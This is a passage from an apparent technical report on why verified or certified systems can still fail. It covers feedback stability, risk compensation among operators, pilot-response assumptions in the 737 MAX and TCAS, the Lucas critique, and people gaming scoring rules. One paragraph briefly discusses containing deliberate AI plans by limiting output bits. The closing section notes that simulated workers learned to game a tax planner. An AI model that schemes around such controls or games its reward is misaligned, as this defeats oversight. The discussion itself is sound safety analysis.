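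Control engineers analyse loops like this with the small-gain theorem, which goes back to Zames's *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (1966). The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If two stable systems feed into each other and the product of their gains γ₁ and γ₂ is less than 1, the theorem guarantees that the loop is stable, so bounded inputs produce bounded signals. Nagira, Hosoe and Hagiwara give a version for systems that change in discrete steps, which suits households that respond round by round.

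LTH's *Input–output stability*, a lecture from Lund University's engineering faculty, includes a short proof. Let r₁ and r₂ be the signals that enter the loop from outside, and let e₁ be the total signal into the first system. What comes back round the loop adds at most γ₁γ₂ times the size of e₁. Rearranging gives

‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖r₁‖ + γ₂‖r₂‖)/(1 − γ₁γ₂)

With an outside signal of 3.5 MW, no second signal and γ₁γ₂ = k, this is the charging formula.

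The theorem is useful for omitted variables because engineers need only an upper limit on each gain. They could treat the households and the supplier as a single unknown system with a gain of at most k, without modelling anyone's decisions. But a stable loop can still be unsafe. At k = 0.5, the charging loop is stable but overloads the line by 3 MW.

The theorem can also be too conservative, since it accounts for how strong the feedback is but not whether it reinforces or opposes the original signal. In one of LTH's examples, it guarantees stability only for feedback strengths below 0.5, although an exact analysis shows the loop is stable at any positive strength. Similarly, if a busy midnight made electricity more expensive and each added MW reduced other demand by half a MW, the fleet would add only 2.33 MW to the line.

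### Adaptive controllers that came with stability proofs

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as it runs so that a machine whose properties are partly unknown behaves as desired. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several such controllers would always keep their systems stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the proofs depended on the unrealistic assumption that designers know the machine's relative degree. This number determines how the machine responds to very fast signals, and models of physical machines are usually poor at those frequencies.

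The main test case was a simulated machine with two parts. The part in the designers' model responds over about one second. The omitted part is roughly 15 times faster and passes slow signals through almost unchanged, so leaving it out would seem reasonable. The simulations ran the controller with different commands and disturbances.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
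| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 | output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

The omitted part delays fast signals. At 16.1 radians per second the delay is half a cycle, so the controller's corrections reinforce the error instead of reducing it. The original proofs relied on passivity, a property that limits the delay to a quarter of a cycle.

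The last two failures have a different cause. The controller multiplies the error by another signal and sums the products over time. If both signals contain the same oscillation, the sum keeps growing and the controller's settings drift, even while the output looks steady. This mechanism has infinite gain, so the small-gain theorem cannot guarantee stability, however small the gain of the omitted part. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so if the disturbance is halved, the system lasts four times as long. An engineer who tested such a controller only briefly could easily conclude that it was safe.

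In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 they accepted using such algorithms where a backup controller or another safety net could guarantee stability. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström explained the drift differently. He argued that a constant command provides enough information to determine only one setting, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift together along a curve. A slow and sufficiently strong oscillation in the command would determine both, and engineers could switch off adaptation when the signals carried too little information. In the 1985 paper, Rohrs and colleagues describe enriching the command in this way as part of a delicate trade-off, and warn that such a system may tolerate only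 extremely small modelling errors.

*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) treats Rohrs's counterexample as one of several failures that researchers have since learned to explain and avoid. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that, in systems with one state variable, keeping the controller's settings within fixed limits prevents the blow-up for a class of omitted dynamics that includes Rohrs's. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) uses the small-gain theorem to prove that another adaptive controller tolerates some unmodelled dynamics.

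Newer proofs often put an explicit limit on the size of what the model omits. Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, proves that one adaptive controller keeps a broad class of nonlinear systems stable if the mismatch between model and system is small enough, with a lasting error that depends on the mismatch. The size of the mismatch is an environment assumption that someone still has to justify, and a good fit to past data is not enough. Li gives an example with no limits on the estimated parameter, in which each new estimate matches every past observation exactly while the output doubles at every step.

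### Errors that accumulate step by step

If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε = 0.001 per step, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues gives the 97 per cent guarantee for one night of charging. The guarantee falls to about 37 per cent over a month of nights (about 1,000 steps) and below 1 in 100,000 over a year (11,680 steps). These figures are lower limits. The true probability of meeting the specification may be much higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

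A 97 per cent guarantee over a month would require an ε of about 0.00003. To establish that from records with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 98,000 independent quarter-hours without an error, which is more than eight years of nights. Conditions would also have to stay the same throughout, including any effects of the schedule itself.

The bound holds only if ε is at least the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε is instead the average chance of an error at each step, errors could be spread so that every run of 1,000 steps contains one, and the guaranteed probability of an error-free run is zero. Errors from omitted variables often cluster instead, because they share a cause. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the supplier introduces a cheap rate, and the model is otherwise correct, the probability of no error is 99.9 per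 cent over any number of steps. But if the supplier does introduce the rate, the model is wrong every midnight, and the bound does not distinguish a single brief overload from one every night.

The schedule can also change ε. In the earlier example with randomly varying demand, the schedule's indirect effect raised the chance of an overload in each quarter-hour from about 1 in 2,300 to about 1 in 11. This lowers the bound for a night from 98.6 per cent to about 5 per cent.

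Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated plans, as the most worrying scenarios assume, then sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. This is a good argument when the danger is a deliberate plan, which other researchers hope to contain by limiting the number of bits in an output, but it is weaker for accidents. Nobody planned the cheap midnight rate, for example, and it could overload the line even if no human or AI had an accurate model of the electricity market.

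## Operators and users who take more risk because a system is verified

In the charging example, an operator who used to watch the power line turned to other work once the schedule had a certificate. This was reasonable, since watching takes effort and the certificate made an overload look unlikely. **Risk compensation** means taking less care because you believe you are better protected. It can cancel some or all of a safety improvement, or even leave the risk higher than before.

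### Care as a choice of effort

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours, and its operator catches 90 per cent of the failures before they do harm. A verified replacement fails once in 5,000 hours, but the operator pays less attention and catches 40 per cent.

| | Failures per 10,000 hours | Share caught | Harm per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Verified system, same care | 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
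| Verified system, break-even | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Verified system, reduced care | 2 | 40% | 1.2 |

With the same care, the replacement would have cut harm by 0.8. The reduced care adds 1.0, so harm rises by 0.2 overall. If λ is the failure rate and m is the share of failures the operator misses, harm is λm, and replacing the system changes it by

(λ₁ − λ₀)m₀ + λ₁(m₁ − m₀)

The left-hand term is the direct gain in safety, and the right-hand term is the effect of reduced care. Inattention can do only a limited amount of damage. If the replacement had been ten times as reliable as the original, harm could not have risen even if the operator had caught nothing.

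Economists treat the level of care as a choice. Suppose each harmful failure costs the operator D, through injury or blame, and that keeping the missed share down to m takes effort worth c(m). The operator then chooses m to minimise

λmD + c(m)

When λ falls, care brings less benefit, so the operator takes less care. How much less depends on how the effort grows. In each row below, the original system has a catch rate of 90 per cent, and the failure rate then falls to a fifth of its original value.

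| How effort grows | c(m) | New catch rate | Harm per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the missed share doubles the effort | k/m | 78% | 0.45 |
| Halving the missed share always takes the same extra effort | −k ln m | 50% | 1.0 |
| Effort grows with the square of the share caught | k(1 − m)² | 18% | 1.64 |

Equally sensible operators could therefore cancel about a third of the direct gain, all of it, or more than all of it, and only measurements can show which is typical. The operator is better off in all three cases, because staying at 90 per cent was an option. People who suffer the harm without saving any effort may be worse off.

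For a verified output, it also matters which failures remain. Suppose the world model represents the causes of eight of the original ten failures but omits the variables behind the other two. A proof can eliminate the eight, leaving the two in the table. The operator was the only protection against those two, and the certificate gave the operator a reason to stop looking. If the operator had relaxed only about the failures the proof covers, harm would have fallen to 0.2.

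A catch rate can also fall without anyone choosing to be less careful. A partly automated car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road. A driver who picks up a phone because the car seems safe is compensating. **Automation complacency** is a decline in monitoring as people get used to a reliable system. For example, a driver may mean to watch the road but stop noticing it after an uneventful hour. **Loss of skill**, or deskilling, affects a driver who notices the danger and tries to take over but reacts badly for lack of practice. Overload is a different problem, which affects remote operators who supervise too many driverless cars. Fines might deter the driver with the phone, but they would do little to help a driver who has lost the skill to take over.

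### Seat belts and anti-lock brakes

The longest dispute about the size of risk compensation concerns cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels mandatory (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman asked how many people would have died without the rules. He recalled in a Chicago Booth Review interview (2016) that his research assistant compared that estimate with actual deaths and could not find any benefit. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman attributed this to drivers taking more risks, with deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars offsetting any lives saved inside them.

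The effort model can produce this pattern. A seat belt lowers D, the driver's loss from a crash, but doesn't protect pedestrians. If each halving of the missed share takes the same effort, halving D doubles the number of crashes, so the driver's expected loss stays the same while the pedestrians' loss doubles.

Other researchers doubted that the effect was so large. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced vehicle occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found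 little or no offsetting.

All this evidence is indirect. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests found offsetting behaviour but relied on aggregate data. Such data can show that fewer lives were saved than engineers predicted, but drivers' behaviour is only one possible reason. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) makes a similar criticism of nearly all the earlier work.

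A study of taxis in Munich came closer to an experiment, because researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking. Anti-lock brakes had performed well on test tracks, and one analysis of German crash records predicted that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. But the two groups of drivers had about the same overall crash rate, although the types of crashes differed. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, describes the hypothesis behind their research on these brakes, which comes from the theory of risk homeostasis. The theory holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they accept, so a device that does not change that level cannot reduce accidents in the long run.

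This theory predicts equal crash rates, but equal rates do not prove it. The British transport research organisation TRL found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, and concluded that many drivers fail to benefit from the brakes even when they know about them. One possible explanation is that younger men are physically better able to use them. In that case, the accidents would result from difficulty using the brakes, and drivers need not have chosen to take more risk.

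Complete offsetting also appears in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them. Racing drivers and taxi drivers both have more to gain from speed than most people, so they may be unusually willing to trade safety for it.

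For ordinary drivers and mandatory equipment, the reanalyses of Peltzman's work suggest that riskier driving offsets at most part of the safety benefit. A 2006 review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, a Flemish road-safety research centre, likewise concludes that behaviour sometimes offsets the intended effects of safety measures, and that researchers have demonstrated this for several of them. None of these figures applies directly to AI outputs, but they give a reason to measure operators' behaviour before and after certification, since it isn't safe to assume either no offsetting or complete offsetting.

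### Colonoscopy and mammography with AI

Medicine provides some of the best data on how people work with AI assistance. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI assistance raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

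Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

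The comparison was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained after statistical adjustment, though seasonal or other changes could still have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and treats the result as an early signal.

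Deliberately saving effort also doesn't explain the drop well, because the doctors knew when the AI was off and had no reason to rely on it then. A habit of waiting for the AI's markers or a real loss of skill would explain it better. A Norwegian trial helps to separate these two explanations. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

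| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the decline may be temporary, which fits a change of habit better than a lasting loss of skill. But the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of roughly five points. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may not have relied on it much.

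The total effect at the Polish centres could still have been positive. After AI arrived, the doctors carried out 734 examinations with it and 648 without it. If detection rose by 8.1 points in the examinations with AI and fell by 6.0 points in those without it, the average rate rose by about 1.5 points. The true gain could be smaller, because when the same doctors alternate between the two methods in a trial, any decline in their unaided work makes the AI look better.

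A Swedish breast screening trial found better results with less human effort. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

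| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers found between screenings was not statistically significant, but the trial met its target of showing that AI support was not substantially worse. These results already include the effects of any complacency among the radiologists, because the trial measured the radiologists and the AI system together. The trial's designers had also decided where to save effort, whereas the operator who stops watching a certified power line makes that decision alone. The trial did not test how well the radiologists would read mammograms if the AI became unavailable.

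### Labels and how carefully people check

An AI output usually comes with some information about its origin, which can change how users check it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), programmers described how they review pull requests (proposed changes to software). For complicated logic, 52.6 per cent said they would rely on a human author's reasoning, but only 15.0 per cent would trust an AI system's code because it had passed its tests. About half said they examined AI-written code more strictly.

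People's descriptions of their own checking can be inaccurate. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers spent longer reviewing code labeled as written by a language model but did not examine it more closely. According to the paper, companies often demand more careful review of such code without specifying what that involves.

Some checks are also weaker than they sound. A program can run without errors and still compute the wrong quantity. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) asked scientists how they validate AI-written code. In response, 52.8 per cent said they ran the code to see whether it worked without errors, while only 2.8 per cent mentioned a test suite.

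Labelling an output as verified is likely to make people check it less. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined a university course in which students received AI-generated study materials that an expert had checked. The students' accounts suggest that they relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves. Their trust rested on a tutor they knew, so a label from an anonymous checker might have influenced them less. *Verified, not generated* warns that people can keep relying on a label after the checking behind it has become cursory, and recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when.

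A formal certificate is less exposed to that problem, because the verifier checks the thousandth output as strictly as the first, although the world model behind it can become outdated. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the words "formally verified" change how carefully people check an AI output. A useful experiment would attach the label at random to identical outputs and plant errors both inside and outside the scope of the proof. It would be dangerous if the label made people miss more errors outside that scope, but if they missed more only inside it, they would be skipping checks that the proof had made unnecessary.

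### Pilots' reactions to a faulty sensor

In safety arguments, engineers often treat human reactions as assumptions about the system's environment. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the airflow. A false reading from a single sensor could activate it, which contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

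Boeing's safety assessment relied on a model of what pilots would do, though it was not a formal proof. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counteract it without exceptional skill, and act immediately to reduce the force on the controls. On this basis Boeing classified the failure as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and this classification determined which safety requirements the system had to meet. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* gives the assumed reaction time as four seconds or less.

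Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls, but did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the sensor's false reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong amid all of these alerts. The crew of an earlier flight on the first aircraft had the same fault and switched off the automatic movement only after it had happened several times. The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

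The faulty sensor both caused the failure and made it harder for the pilots to catch. Feeling protected did not make the pilots less careful, so this was not risk compensation. The earlier arithmetic treated λ and m as separate numbers, so an engineer could measure the catch rate in a quiet simulator and multiply. With the faulty sensor, that catch rate was the wrong one to use.

Boeing had evidence of this risk in 2012. According to the House Transportation Committee, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator that year and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded the incident in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to CBS News, Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

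After the first crash, the FAA predicted that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. If one in 20 failed instead and the other assumptions stayed the same, the prediction would rise to more than 75. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. Broderick reports in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025.

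### Collision-avoidance advisories

When two aircraft come too close, a system called TCAS issues resolution advisories, which are orders to the pilots to change or limit how fast they climb or descend. The system's designers assume a standard pilot, who responds to a first advisory within about five seconds and accelerates the aircraft at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. If the advisory changes, the assumed delay is 2.5 seconds, with up to 0.35 g in the most urgent cases, according to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*.

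The European air traffic agency Eurocontrol compared this standard pilot with a year of radar recordings. It analysed 1,176 advisories that lasted more than eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to respond. Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that pilots correctly followed only 38 per cent. In 58 per cent, or about 680 advisories, they did not follow the order or moved in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after an advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30 per cent, however long the advisory lasted.

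Pilots' own accounts give a much lower figure. *TCAS RA Survey* estimates that they fail to follow about 11 per cent of advisories. The survey and the radar study measured different things, but pilots may also not realise that they responded too weakly or too late. In 45 per cent of the cases that pilots reported, they chose not to comply because they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. This can be sensible, since many advisories concern aircraft that are already safely separated. The radar figures therefore do not show how much danger the pilots were in, and Eurocontrol acknowledges that its study could not determine this directly.

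An average compliance rate can also mislead. Londner and Moss (2017) warn in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that simulations which treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk where pilots are unlikely to respond. Suppose pilots ignore 20 per cent of advisories overall but 50 per cent in the encounters most likely to end in a collision. A simulation that uses the average would underestimate the number of ignored advisories in those encounters by a factor of 2.5.

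Formal proofs about models of ACAS X, the FAA's next-generation collision avoidance system, depend on similar assumptions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes that the assumptions behind the earlier proofs include the pilot's reaction time. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes part of the model by treating the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. This models the other pilot as nondeterministic, so the proof covers that pilot's unhelpful decisions. The pilot of the protected aircraft still has to carry out a winning strategy, which requires more extreme manoeuvres when the other pilot is less helpful.

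## Behavioural responses and price changes

Unlike operators and pilots, who deal with a verified system directly, the households on the charging fleet's power line never see the schedule. They can still overload the line by responding to the low midnight rate that results from it. Economists have studied effects like this for decades, because governments also base new policies on models of how people behaved under the old ones.

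A policy can have such effects in three ways. People adapt to a rule once it rewards or penalises what they do. Prices move when a policy changes how much people buy or sell. Where something is scarce, such as job vacancies or road space, a person who gets it can displace someone else. Price changes and displacement both produce **spillovers**, effects on people or quantities that the policy did not target.

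### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s, economists commonly evaluated a policy by estimating equations from past data and then simulating the economy with the new policy in place. The equations had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside forces, and ε for random shocks. The parameters θ describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. Economists estimated θ from the records and kept it fixed while they tried out different values of x.

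In 1976, Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that this method is invalid. The parameters θ summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect. If λ describes the policy, θ should therefore be a function θ(λ). A new policy changes both x and θ, so holding θ fixed in a world model is an error.

Suppose, for example, that firms produce 0.5 per cent more for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what they expected. If inflation has averaged 2 per cent and firms expect that rate, output will have been 1 per cent above its trend in years with 4 per cent inflation. A government that relies on this record and keeps inflation at 4 per cent to make the extra output permanent will lose it once firms expect 4 per cent.

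Lucas also estimated how large the error can be for a tax credit that encourages firms to invest. Earlier economists had calculated its effect as if firms believed the credit was permanent. Governments often intend such a credit to be temporary, so that firms bring their purchases forward, as shoppers do during a sale. In Lucas's model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

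Here r is the annual cost of capital and δ is the annual rate of depreciation. The probability that the credit is in force next year is p if it is in force this year and q if it is not. Lucas used r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15.

| What firms expect | p | q | Value of the formula | Effect relative to a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credit that is rare but permanent | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| A credit that lasts one year, with five years between credits on average | 0 | 0.2 | 1.31 | 4.5 |
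| A credit that is frequent but always temporary | 0 | 1 | 1.99 | 6.9 |

The realistic ratio is probably somewhat below 4.5, because firms in the model adjust fully within a year. The standard method could still be wrong by a factor of several.

Lucas accepted that existing models were good at short-term forecasting. Forecasters regularly adjusted their equations to fit recent data, so they could follow slow changes in θ. But a model that forecasts the next few months well can be useless for predicting the effects of an untried policy. He thought economists could make such predictions for stable rules that people understand, because they could then estimate θ(λ). He saw little hope of predicting responses to unannounced, case-by-case decisions.

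Keynesian economists questioned whether such shifts explained the rise in both inflation and unemployment in the 1970s, and tried to test for the shifts. The critique proves that θ can change with policy, but finding out how much it changes in a particular case requires data.

### College subsidies and graduates' wages

A partial-equilibrium analysis holds prices fixed, while a general-equilibrium analysis lets them adjust to the policy. *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) compares the two for a college tuition subsidy, using a simulation that matched US data from the mid-1980s.

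In a model that left out changes in wages, a $500 subsidy raised college attendance by 5.3 per cent. In a model that let wages adjust, the subsidy raised attendance by only 0.46 per cent, less than a tenth as much. When more people go to college, graduates' wages fall relative to other workers' wages, so people who foresee this have less reason to enrol.

Standard evaluations also wrongly assume that a subsidy affects only the people who change their minds about college. The simulation of a much larger subsidy, $5,000, shows effects on other people too, measured as changes in lifetime value in 1995 dollars.

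| Group | Share of people | Earnings, before the tax rise | Overall, after taxes, tuition and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college with or without the subsidy | 52.8% | +$9,512 | −$24 |
| College only with the subsidy | 2.5% | −$4,231 | +$1,411 |
| College only without the subsidy | 0.3% | −$46,711 | −$879 |
| College with or without the subsidy | 44.4% | −$7,654 | +$420 |

About 97 per cent of people made the same choice about college with or without the subsidy, yet it changed their earnings by thousands of dollars. Workers without degrees became scarcer and earned more, but higher taxes cancelled the gain. A few people gave up college because of the subsidy, which a model with fixed wages would not predict.

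These results come from a simulation, so they depend on how well it represents the labour market, although Heckman and colleagues found the same pattern under several alternative assumptions. They also depend on whether people foresee wage changes. If people expected wages to stay the same, the short-run rise in attendance was close to the fixed-wage estimate, so an early evaluation could have supported the wrong model.

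### Jobs found and jobs displaced

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a large French experiment that measured displacement directly. It studied a programme in which private agencies helped young graduates who had been looking for a job for at least six months. The agencies received most of their fee only if a client found a lasting job and kept it.

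An ordinary trial would randomly offer help to some job seekers and compare them with the rest. But if the people who are helped take jobs the others would have got, the comparison group does worse than it would have without the programme. The measured benefit then includes the harm to the comparison group.

Crépon and colleagues avoided this by randomising twice. They first randomly set the share of job seekers who would be offered help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They then chose the individuals within each market at random. Job seekers in the markets with no offers showed what happens without the programme.

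Among people who were unemployed at the start, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than those without an offer in the same markets. But people without an offer in these markets were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in markets with no programme. Most of the apparent benefit was therefore displacement. The net effect of an offer was about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

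Only about a third of the people offered the programme took part, so the effect on participants was larger. A comparison within the same markets suggests that 57 of every 1,000 participants found long-term jobs because of the programme. A comparison with markets that had no programme reduces this to 36. There were about 2,300 non-participants for every 1,000 participants, and the estimates imply that 48 of them lost out on a job. That is a net loss of 12 jobs, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero or a gain. The programme cost 585 euros more per person than ordinary help, so an evaluation that ignored displacement would have put the cost of each job at about 10,000 euros. The gains had vanished after 12 months.

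The evidence for displacement is uneven. Across the whole sample, the 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The losses were concentrated among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. They were also much larger where jobs were scarce. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, puts the loss at 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets. This fits a model in which the number of jobs does not grow fast enough to absorb extra searching. In stronger markets, Crépon and colleagues found no significant displacement, and they cite an evaluation of a British programme for unemployed young people that found none either.

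### Learning to satisfy a scoring rule

When an algorithm makes decisions about people, they have an incentive to change whatever it measures. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. People who had faced the question were more likely to hide their televisions in a later survey, apparently to look poorer, and reported ownership fell by 16 per cent.

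Such rules can now affect whole populations. Kenya uses machine learning to predict people's incomes from their answers to dozens of questions about how they live and what they own, and charges them for healthcare as a percentage of the predicted income, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran an experiment with about 1,500 smartphone owners in Kenya to measure how people adapt (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, as some lending apps do to decide who gets a loan. In some weeks the app paid participants for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. People's responses showed how easily they could change each behaviour. In later weeks the app paid up to 1,000 shillings to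 people whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners.

The researchers assume that a person whose natural level of some behaviour is x₀ chooses the level x that maximises

βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

A person who starts at x₀ does best by choosing x = x₀ + β/c, where β is the reward per unit and c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. A standard algorithm assumes that people will stay at x₀. The "strategy-robust" algorithm instead searches for the rule that will predict best after everyone has moved to x₀ + β/c.

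The paper's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives the rules for predicting income and the estimated values of c, which are 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. The formula then implies the following weekly changes for a typical participant.

| Rule for predicting income | Reward per text sent | Reward per call made | Change in texts sent | Change in calls made |
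|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.50¢ | +0.66¢ | −14 | +1.4 |
| Strategy-robust | −0.10¢ | +0.53¢ | −3 | +1.1 |

High earners sent fewer texts and made more calls. Texts are easy to cut, so the strategy-robust rule gives them only a fifth of the weight. Calls are harder to change and keep most of theirs. (Each rule also uses one other measure of texting.)

When the researchers revealed the rules to participants, the performance of the standard rules fell by 23 per cent and that of the strategy-robust rules by 9.3 per cent. Both figures have wide margins of error, but the strategy-robust method clearly reduced the loss. It also loses little accuracy when the rule stays secret, since the predicted error for income rises only from $3.57 to $3.58.

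Companies usually respond to gaming by keeping their rules secret and retraining them regularly. Secrecy partly worked in the experiment, where participants who knew only that the app rewarded high earners often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But people can work out a secret rule over time, and each retraining responds to the previous round of gaming, so the process may never settle.

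The strategy-robust method is close to what Lucas recommended, because the researchers estimated how behaviour depends on the rule instead of assuming that behaviour stays fixed. The method needed experiments to measure c, but a survey might replace some of them. The appendix tests a rule based on people's answers to hypothetical questions about how they would respond to rewards. Its predicted error for income after disclosure is $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the rule based on experiments.

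The experiment covered only how participants adapted to the rule. Each participant's payment depended on their own phone use, so one person's success could not reduce another's reward. A lender with a limited budget would also have to consider displacement, because lending to one applicant leaves less money for others.

### Tax policy for simulated workers

Another way to allow for people's responses is to simulate them. *The AI Economist* (2021) presents a system in which one AI, the planner, sets income taxes while simulated workers decide how to earn and spend. The workers learn to maximise their own long-term well-being, and the planner learns to maximise a measure of social welfare. They train together, so each adapts to the other's choices.

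Training the workers and the planner together is difficult because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Zheng and colleagues, who built the system, made training more stable by letting the workers adapt to random taxes before introducing the planner.

In a simple one-step economy, the planner found the taxes that economic theory recommends. In more complicated economies, it achieved higher social welfare and a better trade-off between equality and productivity than the standard alternatives, even though workers learned to game the tax system.

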